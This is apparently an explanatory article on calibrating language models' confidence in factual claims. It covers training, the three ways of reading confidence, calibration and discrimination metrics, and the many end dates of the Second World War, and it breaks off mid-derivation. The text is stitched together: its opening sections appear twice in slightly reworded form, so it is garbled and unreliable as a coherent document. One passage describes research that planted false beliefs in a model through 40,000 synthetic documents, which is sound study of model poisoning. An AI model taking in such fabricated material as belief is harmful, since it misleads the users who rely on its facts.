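# Can language models learn to hold factual claims as opinions with calibrated confidence?

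## What it means to hold a fact with a degree of confidence

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many factual questions from memory. Asked when the Second World War ended, a model will usually give a single date, in the same tone it uses for the boiling point of water. It rarely indicates how likely the date is to be right. Research on calibration tries to give each claim a confidence that matches how often claims with that confidence are true.

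### How a model comes to store claims

A language model memorises facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. Developers run the model through an enormous amount of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token comes next. Parameters that favour "Malabo" after "the capital of Equatorial Guinea is" predict better than parameters that don't, and this statistical association, as the maths magazine Plus explains, produces a chatbot's correct answer. That Malabo is the capital of Equatorial Guinea is then a stored claim, a factual statement that the model can produce from its training without looking anything up. This stage produces a base model, which can only continue text. Further training, known as post-training, turns it into an assistant.

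Nothing in the prediction stage separates truth from error. The training text carries no true-or-false labels, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, and the model sees only examples of fluent language. A peace treaty, a novel, a columnist's opinion and a forum post with the wrong year all count in the same way, as text to predict. (Developers do filter their sources, but a good document can still contain a bad date.)

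How firmly a claim lodges depends a good deal on how often the topic comes up. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of published works and some with fewer than fifty, and checked the references against library databases. The quality of recall followed a simple formula:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

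Here $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The other Greek letters are constants fitted to the data. Multiplying either the model's size or the topic's literature by ten therefore adds a fixed amount to the input of $\sigma$. The two quantities explained 60% of the variation across 16 models, and between 74% and 94% within single model families. References are an unusual kind of fact, and a count of papers only approximates what the training text contained. But *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar link for other facts, using successive snapshots of OLMo, a model whose training text is open to inspection. *LMEnt* (2025) reports, however, that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and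 forgets, and that the point in training at which a fact first appears may also matter.

Frequency is a poor basis for memory, since people repeat some errors very often and write down some truths only once. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) bears on whether models at least discount dubious sources. The researchers wrote 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual figure is 350 °F), and trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on them. The model then applied claims like this in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and mostly defended them when a second model argued against them for four turns. Rewriting the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference to how well the model adopted the claim, though replacing technical language with lay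 language weakened the effect somewhat. The paper cites earlier work by Krasheninnikov and others in which models did learn to favour reliable-looking sources, so the question remains open.

The extra training was less effective for false claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The model gave up these claims more easily when challenged, and they left internal traces that distinguished them from true statements. The probability that the model assigned to a false claim before the extra training predicted fairly well how firmly it would hold the claim afterwards. So a model has something like a filter, but the filter seems to respond to how well a claim fits with the rest of the training text, and a wrong date for a minor battle would fit perfectly well.

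### Treating every claim as an opinion

If training never sorts claims into facts and opinions, one response is to treat every claim a model stores as an opinion and use "fact" for the opinions it holds with very high confidence. The idea has a long history in philosophy, where a person's degree of belief in a statement is called credence. Richard Jeffrey argued in the twentieth century that nobody knows any fact for certain. An opinion in this sense is a claim about the world, such as "the war ended on 2 September 1945", and calling it an opinion does not change whether it is true. Matters of taste, such as "chocolate is better than vanilla", are excluded because they have no correct answer to be confident about.

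*Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a quick argument that models can have opinions: they know that Paris is the capital of France, to know something is to believe it, and so they have beliefs. The paper then discusses the argument's weak point, which is whether anything inside a model represents the world or the model merely predicts text reliably. The proposal doesn't require an answer to this question, only a probability that someone can extract from the model and compare with the record of right and wrong answers.

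A calibrated model would express different levels of confidence in different claims, something like 99.9% that Paris is the capital of France and perhaps 2% in a guess at an obscure chemist's birthday. Putting "I think" in front of every sentence would hide that difference. An article in Plus gives the example of a doctor who asks a model for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The doctor would feel reassured if the model were 99% confident, but would ask some human experts if it were 65% confident. The same hedge on every answer would not help the doctor decide whether to consult them.

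Declining to answer is a cruder way of expressing confidence, with a single cut-off instead of a scale. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined only 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. Of the questions each model did answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini got about 46% right and o4-mini about 24%. That is a large improvement, but more than half of gpt-5-thinking-mini's answers were still wrong, and readers would have no indication of which ones.

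### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence in an answer in three main ways. They read the probability the model assigns to the answer, count how often it gives the same answer when they repeat the question, or ask it to state its confidence as a number or a phrase.

**Answer probability.** Before it produces each token, a model computes a probability for every token it might produce. Suppose an answer consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.4 and 0.9. The probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. Since products shrink as answers get longer, many researchers take the geometric mean instead, which here is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines the reading in this way for an answer of $m$ tokens with probabilities $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_m$:

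$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln \ell_i\right)$$

Each number measures the probability of a particular wording. "2 September 1945" and "September 2, 1945" are the same claim, but the model splits its probability between them. A variant called P(True) avoids this problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true, and taking the probability of "true" as the confidence.

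One measure of a model's confidence is how often it gives the same answer when asked a question repeatedly. Chatbots normally pick each token partly at random, so their answers can vary. If 7 of 10 answers give the same date, the model's confidence in that date is 0.7 by this measure. The degree to which a model's answers concentrate on one option is called output consistency. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) notes that psychologists have proposed that human confidence works similarly, with people feeling sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree.

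**Stated confidence.** The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. The reply may be a percentage or a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure", but both are more generated text and need not reflect the other two readings. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) gave an early reason to doubt such replies. The researchers inserted phrases of certainty and doubt into trivia questions for GPT-3, which answered 42% correctly after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". The model may simply have learned where people use such phrases, since in a popular training dataset expressions of doubt tended to appear with answers on question-and-answer sites, and expressions of certainty with questions.

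The three readings often disagree. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation, it gave three different titles, all wrong, in a tone that suggested high confidence. A model can also give the same wrong answer consistently. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 and then asked each question three more times. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine wrong answers all three times, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight. These counts are small, but the mechanism is plain enough, since a model that has firmly learned a misconception will repeat it every time it is asked.

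Stated numbers have a different defect. They may hardly vary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small assistants of 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not the answer is right.

Answer probability is very sensitive to the text before the answer, though it looks like the most objective of the three because it comes straight from the model's computation. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the probability of the same answers in different contexts, across five open models and four sets of questions. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, together with a request to state confidence. The probability was usually lower than the share of right answers in the bare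 context and always higher in the fuller one. I suspect that the question of which is the model's "real" confidence has no answer.

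## What it means to hold a fact with a degree of confidence

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many factual questions from memory. A model asked when the Second World War ended will usually give a single date, in the same tone it uses for the boiling point of water. The reply rarely indicates how likely the date is to be right. Research on calibration tries to give each claim a confidence that matches how often claims with that confidence turn out to be true.

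### How a model comes to store claims

A language model memorises facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. Developers run the model through an enormous quantity of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Parameters that favour "Malabo" after "the capital of Equatorial Guinea is" predict better, and, as the maths magazine Plus explains, a chatbot answers correctly because of this statistical association. That Malabo is the capital of Equatorial Guinea is then a stored claim, a factual statement that the model can produce from its training without looking anything up. This stage produces a base model, which can only continue text. Further training, known as post-training, turns it into an assistant.

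Nothing in the prediction stage separates truth from error. The training text carries no true-or-false labels, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, and the model sees only examples of fluent language. A peace treaty, a novel, a columnist's opinion and a forum post with the wrong year all count in the same way, as text to predict. (Developers do filter their sources, but a good document can still contain a bad date.)

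How firmly a claim lodges depends a good deal on how often its topic comes up. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of published works and some with fewer than fifty, and checked the references against bibliographic databases. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the quality of recall followed a simple formula:

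$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The researchers fitted the remaining constants to the data. Multiplying either $P$ or $S$ by ten adds a fixed amount to the input of $\sigma$. The two quantities explained 60% of the variation across the 16 models, and between 74% and 94% within single model families. References are an unusual kind of fact, and a count of papers is only a proxy for what the training text contained. But *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar link between frequency and recall across successive snapshots of another model, OLMo. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model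 learns and forgets, and that when a fact first appears in training may also matter.

Memory that depends on frequency can mislead, because people repeat some errors very often and write down some truths only once. Discounting dubious sources could help, and Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Believe It or Not*. They generated 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual figure is 350 °F), and trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on them. The model then applied claims like this in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and mostly defended them when a second model argued against them for four turns. The claim took hold equally well whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, though replacing technical language with lay language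 weakened it somewhat. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work by Krasheninnikov and others suggesting that models can learn to favour reliable-looking sources, so the question remains open.

However, claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, gave way more easily under challenge and left internal traces that distinguished them from true statements. The probability the model gave a false claim before the extra training predicted fairly well how firmly the claim would take hold. So a model has something like a filter, but it seems to respond to how well a claim fits with the rest of the training text, and a wrong date for a minor battle would fit well.

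### Treating every claim as an opinion

If training never sorts claims into facts and opinions, one response is to drop the distinction and treat every claim a model stores as an opinion. A "fact" is then an opinion that the model holds with very high confidence. The idea has a history in philosophy, where a person's degree of belief in a statement is called credence, and where Richard Jeffrey argued that nobody knows any fact for certain. An opinion in this sense is a claim about the world, such as "the war ended on 2 September 1945", which is still true or false when we call it an opinion. The term doesn't cover matters of taste, such as "chocolate is better than vanilla", which have no correct answer to be confident about.

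*Are language models rational?* (2024) gives a quick argument that models can have opinions: they know that Paris is the capital of France, and to know something is to believe it, so they have beliefs. The weak point, which the paper then takes up, is whether anything inside a model represents the world or whether the model merely predicts text reliably. The proposal doesn't depend on the answer, because it needs only a probability that someone can extract from the model and compare with the record of right and wrong answers.

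Calibration requires a model to hold different claims with very different levels of confidence, such as about 99.9% that Paris is the capital of France and well under 1% for a blind guess at an obscure chemist's birthday. Putting "I think" in front of every sentence would not achieve this, because it would treat both claims alike and the reader would learn nothing from the phrase. Plus describes a doctor who asks a model for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The doctor would feel reassured at 99% but would consult human experts at 65%, and could not tell these cases apart if the model hedged both in the same way.

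Declining to answer is a cruder way of expressing confidence, with a single cut-off instead of a scale. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its gpt-5-thinking-mini gave no specific answer to 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined only 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. So about 46% of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini gave were right, compared with 24% for o4-mini. That is a large improvement, but more than half of the newer model's answers were still wrong, and its decision to answer didn't show which ones.

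### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers mostly estimate a model's confidence by reading the probability it gives to its answer, by counting how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, or by asking it to state its confidence as a number or a phrase.

Answer probability is available because a model computes a probability for every possible token before producing each one. If an answer consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.4 and 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. Since the product shrinks as answers get longer, many researchers take the geometric mean instead, which here is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. Both numbers measure the probability of a particular wording. "2 September 1945" and "September 2, 1945" make the same claim, but the model splits probability between them. A variant known as P(True) avoids this problem. Researchers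 show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and take the probability of "true" as the confidence.

Repeating the question works because chatbots normally pick each token partly at random. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines confidence in an answer as the share of responses that give it, so if 7 of 10 responses give the same date, the confidence in that date is 0.7. Output consistency is the general term for how much a model's answers concentrate on one option. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes a similar psychological theory of human confidence, in which people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree.

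The simplest way to read a model's confidence is to ask for it. The reply may be a percentage or a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure", but it is also generated text and need not reflect the other two readings. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) gave an early reason for suspicion. They inserted phrases of certainty and doubt into trivia questions for GPT-3. On one set, the model answered 42% correctly after "I'm certain it's" and 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". In a popular training dataset, expressions of doubt tended to go with answers on question-and-answer sites, and expressions of certainty with questions, so the model may just have learned where people use such phrases.

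The three readings often differ. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of one author's doctoral dissertation, its tone was confident, but it gave three different titles, all wrong. A model can also give the same wrong answer consistently. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then asked each question three more times. On the 99 questions they kept for analysis, DeepSeek gave nine wrong answers and repeated four of them all three times. Sonnet gave eight wrong answers and repeated two of them all three times. These counts are small, but the mechanism is plain enough. A model that has firmly learned a misconception will repeat it each time it is asked the question.

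Stated numbers have a different defect in that they may barely change from one answer to the next. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not the answer is right.

Answer probability is very sensitive to the text before the answer, although it looks like the most objective of the three because it comes straight from the model's computation. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and measured its probability in different contexts, using five open models and four sets of questions. The average score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question, and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which also included a request for the model's confidence.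 The bare-question score was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and the original-prompt score was too high in all 20. It isn't obvious that either score should count as the model's real confidence.

### Checking confidence against the record

Whichever reading one uses, each answer gets a number, and we test the numbers by comparing them with which answers are right. In an invented example, a model dates 100 historical events, with 90% confidence in 50 of its dates and 60% confidence in the other 50. It gets 40 of the dates right in the 90% group and 30 in the 60% group.

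Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. At 60% the match is exact, since 30 out of 50 is 60%. At 90% the model is overconfident, because only 80% of those dates are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{50}{100}\,|0.90-0.80| + \tfrac{50}{100}\,|0.60-0.60| = 0.05$$

A perfect score is 0. A real model's answers have many different confidence levels, so researchers first sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten.

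Calibration is a property of groups of answers. A single answer, such as a date, is right or wrong, and neither outcome can show that 90% was the correct confidence for it. This makes calibration hard to check at the top of the scale, where the proposal puts its "facts". We should expect about one error among 100 answers at 99% confidence and probably none among 100 at 99.9%, so it is hard to tell the two levels apart with so few answers.

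Discrimination is a separate property: how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has 70 right dates and 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. The right date has the higher confidence in 40 × 20 = 800 pairs, and the two tie in 1,000. AUROC is therefore (800 + 500) / 2,100, or about 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

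Now suppose the model gives the same 100 dates but says 70% for every one. It is right 70% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5. In the original version, someone with time to check half of the dates could check the 60% group and find 20 of the 30 errors. With 70% on every date, they could do no better than check dates at random, and would find about 15.

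The Brier score depends on both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81, while at 60% the scores are 0.16 and 0.36. The original version scores (40 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.205. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, so reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. The table gives the three measures for the same 100 dates under different policies for stating confidence.

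| Confidence stated | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on one half, 60% on the other | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.205 |
| 80% on one half, 60% on the other | 0 | 0.62 | 0.200 |
| 70% on everything | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 50% on everything | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 100% on everything | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.300 |

Lowering the 90% confidence scores to 80% corrects the calibration without changing the AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. The model that gives every answer 50% does badly on all three measures. It is underconfident, and its scores separate correct dates from incorrect ones no better than those of the model that always gives 100%.

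By this measure, real models can discriminate well on easy material. In the trivia study by Meyer and colleagues, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement across repeats. Stated confidence is not always the better reading. For Kim and Kang's smaller models, it averaged 0.702, which was higher than answer probability after the bare question (0.568) but lower than answer probability after the fuller prompt (0.757).

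All of these measures also require an answer key, the list of answers that count as correct. If a confident correct answer is marked wrong, it looks like overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand and found that the automatic marking had rejected four correct answers from DeepSeek and three from Sonnet. One key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, when the model's answer of eight was right. They also dropped a question on the origin of French fries because its answer is disputed.

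## The end of the Second World War as a test case

The Second World War has many end dates with some official standing, although historians agree on the events behind them. Japan and Britain both commemorate the end of the war on 15 August, but an answer key might give 2 September 1945. A model that answers "15 August 1945" with 95% confidence would look badly overconfident against that key, even though its history may be correct. The example therefore helps separate doubt about what happened from doubt about what a question means.

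| Date | What happened | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 1945 | German forces ceased operations, Central European time | Britain, France and much of Europe, for the war in Europe |
| 9 May 1945 | The same ceasefire, Moscow time | Russia and several other former Soviet states |
| 14 August 1945 | President Harry Truman announced Japan's surrender, Washington time | Many Americans, as V-J (Victory over Japan) Day |
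| 15 August 1945 | The same news, Tokyo time, with a broadcast by Emperor Hirohito | Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia |
| 2 September 1945 | Japan signed the surrender | The United States, as its official V-J Day |
| 3 September 1945 | The day after the signing | China, and Russia since 2020 |
| 31 December 1946 | Truman proclaimed the end of hostilities | US law, for example on veterans' status |
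| 19 October 1951 | The United States ended its state of war with Germany | US law |
| 28 April 1952 | The San Francisco peace treaty came into force | Japan, the United States and the other countries that had ratified it |

### The surrenders of 1945

German commanders signed a surrender at Reims in the early hours of 7 May, and a slightly revised version in Berlin late on 8 May. German forces were to cease operations at 23:01 Central European time on 8 May, when it was already 9 May in Moscow. Russia therefore commemorates the same ceasefire a day later than Britain and France. Politics can also affect which date a country marks. Poland officially marked 9 May until 2014 and switched to 8 May in 2015.

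Time zones also explain the two August dates. According to the Truman Library transcript (1945), Truman read out Japan's acceptance of the Allied terms at 7 p.m. on 14 August in Washington, which was 8 a.m. on 15 August in Tokyo. Japanese radio broadcast Hirohito's recorded message at noon on 15 August in Tokyo, according to the Truman Library Institute, which was 11 p.m. on 14 August in Washington.

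Truman told reporters that the proclamation of V-J Day would have to wait for the formal signing of the surrender. Harris's *The Atom Bomb and V-J Day* reports that newspapers printed V-J Day headlines anyway, and that some towns proclaimed the day while others held back. Places that had ordered bars to close on V-J Day had to deal with tickets issued to bars that stayed open. In another Truman Library transcript, from 16 August 1945, a reporter was still asking about the day's legal status, and Truman replied that the surrender "isn't complete".

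President Truman did not keep to one date for the end of the war, even in official statements. Japan's representatives signed the surrender on 2 September 1945 aboard the battleship USS Missouri in Tokyo Bay, when it was still the evening of 1 September in Washington. The recording of Truman's address that evening is dated 1 September (Truman, 1945, *President Truman's Radio Address to the American People after the Signing*). In the address he proclaimed 2 September as V-J Day but added that it was "not yet the day for the formal proclamation of the end of the war" (American Presidency Project, *Radio Address to the American People After the Signing of the Terms*). Eleven months later, in *Proclamation 2698*, Truman (1946) wrote that Japan's surrender on 14 August 1945 had "terminated a conflict world-wide in scope".

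China's Nationalist government began a three-day victory holiday on 3 September 1945, and the People's Republic now commemorates victory on that date. The Soviet Union also made 3 September a holiday, but by 1947 it was a working day again. Russia adopted 2 September as its end-of-war date in 2010 and moved it to 3 September in 2020. In 2023 it added victory over "militaristic Japan" to the day's name, and Japan objected. A model trained mostly on text written before 2020 might well give 2 September as Russia's current date, even if it dated the signing of Japan's surrender correctly.

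### The legal endings

The war took much longer to end in law. Truman (1946) proclaimed that hostilities had ended at noon on 31 December 1946, "although a state of war still exists". The proclamation immediately ended the government's wartime powers under some twenty statutes, and those under another 33 or so were to end later, generally after six months. Under US law on veterans' benefits, service up to that date still counts as service in the Second World War.

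Both Truman and the reporters struggled with the distinction at that morning's news conference. In the transcript from the Truman Library (1946), a reporter asks whether this is what they had meant by "the formal end of the war", and Truman says he thinks it is. Shortly afterwards, a reporter asks whether it would be the formal termination of the war itself. Truman answers that Congress would have to pass a law for that, and that "today's action" would not do it. His answers are consistent only if the first question was about the end of hostilities and the second was about the end of the state of war.

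Congress ended the state of war with Germany by a joint resolution on 19 October 1951. Truman (1951) issued the proclamation on 24 October but gave 19 October as the end date. He said the United States had wanted a peace treaty with a united Germany and blamed Soviet policy for preventing one. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported at the time that Britain and France announced the end of their states of war with Germany while Truman was still asking Congress to act, and that Israel refused to follow. The Soviet Union waited until early 1955, according to RallyPoint's *On January 25, 1955, Russia ends state of war with Germany*, a post that reproduces an encyclopedia article.

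Delegates signed a peace treaty with Japan in San Francisco on 8 September 1951. It came into force on 28 April 1952, when the United States deposited its ratification. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* gives the time as 9:30 a.m. in Washington. The treaty also ended the Allied occupation, as Truman noted that day in the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Termination of the State of War* (1952). In a separate proclamation, Truman described the state of war with Japan as the last remaining one of those Congress had declared against the Axis countries.

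That makes 28 April 1952 a good answer for when the war legally ended for the United States, but a poor one for the whole world, because the Soviet Union, China and India were not parties to the treaty (Sasakawa Peace Foundation, *The signing of the San Francisco Peace Treaty*, 2023). The Republic of China, by then governing from Taiwan, ended its state of war with Japan through a separate treaty (text on the website Exploring Chinese History). The Soviet Union and Japan ended theirs by a joint declaration in 1956.

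Even within US law, the date the war ended could depend on the statute. In 1947 Congress decided that, for interpreting one section of naval law, the war should count as having ended on 25 July 1947, the date of its own resolution. The provision appears in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*, a copy of notes to the US Code. Congress needed a date for the law, and nobody thought that anything had happened in the war that day.

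### Ambiguity, disputed evidence and ignorance

A well-informed model can be almost certain that German forces ceased operations on 8 May, that Japan signed on 2 September and that the treaty came into force in April 1952, because these claims are all true and don't conflict. If it is still unsure how to answer "When did the Second World War end?", it is unsure what the person asking means by "end". This uncertainty comes from ambiguity, since the question has several reasonable readings, each with its own answer.

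Genghis Khan's birth year is uncertain for another reason. The evidence is disputed, meaning that the sources conflict or are missing. The Persian chronicler Rashid al-Din supports 1155, the official Chinese history of the Yuan dynasty supports 1162, and the French scholar Paul Pelliot preferred 1167, based on a minor Chinese text. Most historians accept 1162, and one objection to 1155 is that it would have him leading campaigns into his seventies. At most one of these years can be right, and rewording the question does not help to choose between them.

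The San Francisco treaty came into force for Guatemala on 23 September 1954, according to Verdragenbank's *Treaty of Peace with Japan*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. Few people have had reason to write about this date, and models tend to remember less about topics with a small literature, as Smith and colleagues found for scholarly references. A model might know only that the treaty dates from 1951 and that most ratifications followed within a few years. If it guessed a day at random from a four-year period, it would have about a 0.07% chance of being right. Its uncertainty would come from ignorance, because the question is clear and the date is well documented.

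Sources can conflict even when the evidence is not in dispute. Harris's article, on a US National Archives site, dates the atomic bombing of Hiroshima to 7 August 1945. The bomb fell on 6 August, and no time zone makes it the 7th. This is a slip, and checking the date removes the doubt. The records of the San Francisco treaty also differ slightly. The Office of the Historian names nine countries for which the treaty came into force with Japan on 28 April 1952, while Verdragenbank adds Sri Lanka, which ratified on the same day. The deposit records should settle that too. A model could not distinguish a slip from a real dispute among historians merely by counting the documents on each side.

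A model's training text may also barely mention a dispute. If nearly all of it gives 1162 without comment, the model may put 99% on that year. That confidence would reflect how often people repeat the date, and the surviving evidence doesn't justify it.

These kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. The person asking can clarify an ambiguous question by saying which ending they mean, and can look up a date the model lacks. Neither step will resolve the dispute about Genghis Khan, so the most useful answer there gives the leading year, names the alternatives and explains why historians disagree. A reader given only "60% confident" could not tell which of these situations applied or what to do next.

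### Adding up the readings

A model can combine its uncertainty about the question with its uncertainty about the facts by summing over the readings. For a question $q$, a possible answer $a$ and readings $r$:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r)$$

$P(r \mid q)$ is the probability that the person means reading $r$. $P(a \mid q, r)$ is the probability that $a$ is the correct answer under that reading. The model multiplies the two probabilities for each reading and adds the products.

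All the numbers in the following example are invented. Say that the model gives a probability of 0.60 to the signing of Japan's surrender, 0.25 to the announcement, 0.10 to the end of the war in Europe and 0.05 to the legal end. Under each reading it is 98% confident of the date, which is probably too low for events as well documented as these. The probability of "2 September 1945" is then:

$$0.60 \times 0.98 = 0.588$$

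or about 0.59. The other readings could add a little, since the model might be wrong about the date of the announcement, say, and 2 September might be the correct one. But they could add at most 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.008.

The model's confidence in "2 September" is 0.588, about 41 percentage points short of certainty. Forty of those points come from the chance that the person means something else by "end", and only about one comes from doubt about the date of the signing. If the model became completely certain of every date, its confidence would rise only to 0.60. If the person said that they meant the signing, it would rise to 0.98.

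The question "In what year was Genghis Khan born?" has essentially one reading, with a probability close to 1. If the model puts 0.60 on 1162, almost all of its uncertainty is about the year rather than the meaning of the question. The Guatemalan date works the same way, except that the probability of the answer given that reading is tiny. The formula distinguishes ambiguity from disputed evidence and ignorance, but it can't distinguish those two from each other, because both appear as a low $P(a \mid q, r)$. To tell them apart, the model also needs to estimate whether a good record exists.

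Naming a country or a theatre of war changes the probabilities of the readings. The probabilities in this table are also invented, and the confidence in the date under each reading is again 98%.

| Question | Signing | Announcement | Europe | Legal end | Most probable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the war end? | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 September 1945 (0.59) |
| When did the war end for Japan? | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.05 | 15 August 1945 (0.78) |
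| When did the war end for Britain? | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 15 August 1945 (0.44) |
| When did the war end in Europe? | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 8 May 1945 (0.95) |
| When did Japan sign the surrender? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 September 1945 (0.98) |

Extra detail in a question helps only when it rules out readings. Naming Japan changes the most probable answer, and naming Europe removes almost all the ambiguity. Naming Britain increases the ambiguity, because people there commemorate both 8 May and 15 August. A place can also change the date within a reading, since Japan's surrender was announced on 14 August in Washington and 15 August in Tokyo. The table's answer of 8 May likewise assumes that the person isn't counting by Moscow time.

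The probabilities of the readings are the weak part of this calculation, so it would be reasonable to trust the 0.98 much more than the 0.60. Archives can confirm the date of the signing, but they can't show that 60% of people who ask about the end of the war have the signing in mind. The right figure depends on who is asking. A lawyer working on a veteran's claim is much more likely to want 31 December 1946 than a pupil preparing for a history test. Someone could estimate the probabilities by asking many people what they meant, but the result might not fit the next user.

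This also affects what it means for the 0.59 to be calibrated. Suppose the model answers many ambiguous questions, each with 59% confidence in its leading answer. It is calibrated if about 59% of those answers match what the people asking, or whoever wrote the answer key, had in mind. That forecast is useful, but it is partly about what people meant. A reader who sees "2 September 1945 (59% confident)" will probably think historians are unsure when Japan signed.

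### What the model should answer

The simplest alternative is to give the conventional date and stop. For a quiz that would be fine, and a full list of endings would waste most people's time. But in this example "2 September 1945" on its own has about a 41% chance of not being the date the person wanted, and nothing in the reply would warn them. A better answer starts with the most probable date and briefly covers the alternatives:

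> The usual date is 2 September 1945, when Japan signed the surrender. The war in Europe ended on 8 May 1945, or 9 May by Moscow time. News of Japan's surrender came on 14 August in the United States and 15 August in Japan and Britain, and many people count that as the end. Legally, the United States remained at war with Japan until 28 April 1952. I'm very confident of all these dates. Which one you need depends on the country or event you have in mind.

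The answer expresses high confidence in the dates and doubt only about which one to choose. If a program needs a single date and a confidence level, the model can supply "2 September 1945, 0.59", preferably with a note that the question is ambiguous. When someone asks about the war in Europe, confidence in 8 May is 0.95, so a short answer that mentions Moscow time is enough.

The same approach gives different replies in the other cases. For Genghis Khan's birth year, the model should say that 1162 is the most widely accepted date, that 1155 and 1167 also have support, and that the surviving sources conflict. For Guatemala, a model that never learned the date should say that it doesn't know the exact day, offer a rough period if it has one, and suggest checking a treaty database.

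## What theory says training can and cannot achieve

A model will state 59% for one date and 98% for another only if its training rewards the difference. Proper scoring rules, which statisticians studied long before language models existed, reward it. But a language model chooses its answers as well as its confidence, and under some rewards it can score higher by answering badly. Computing any of these rewards also requires an answer key.

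### Why honesty gets the best expected score

Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states a confidence of $q$. The Brier penalty is $(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is:

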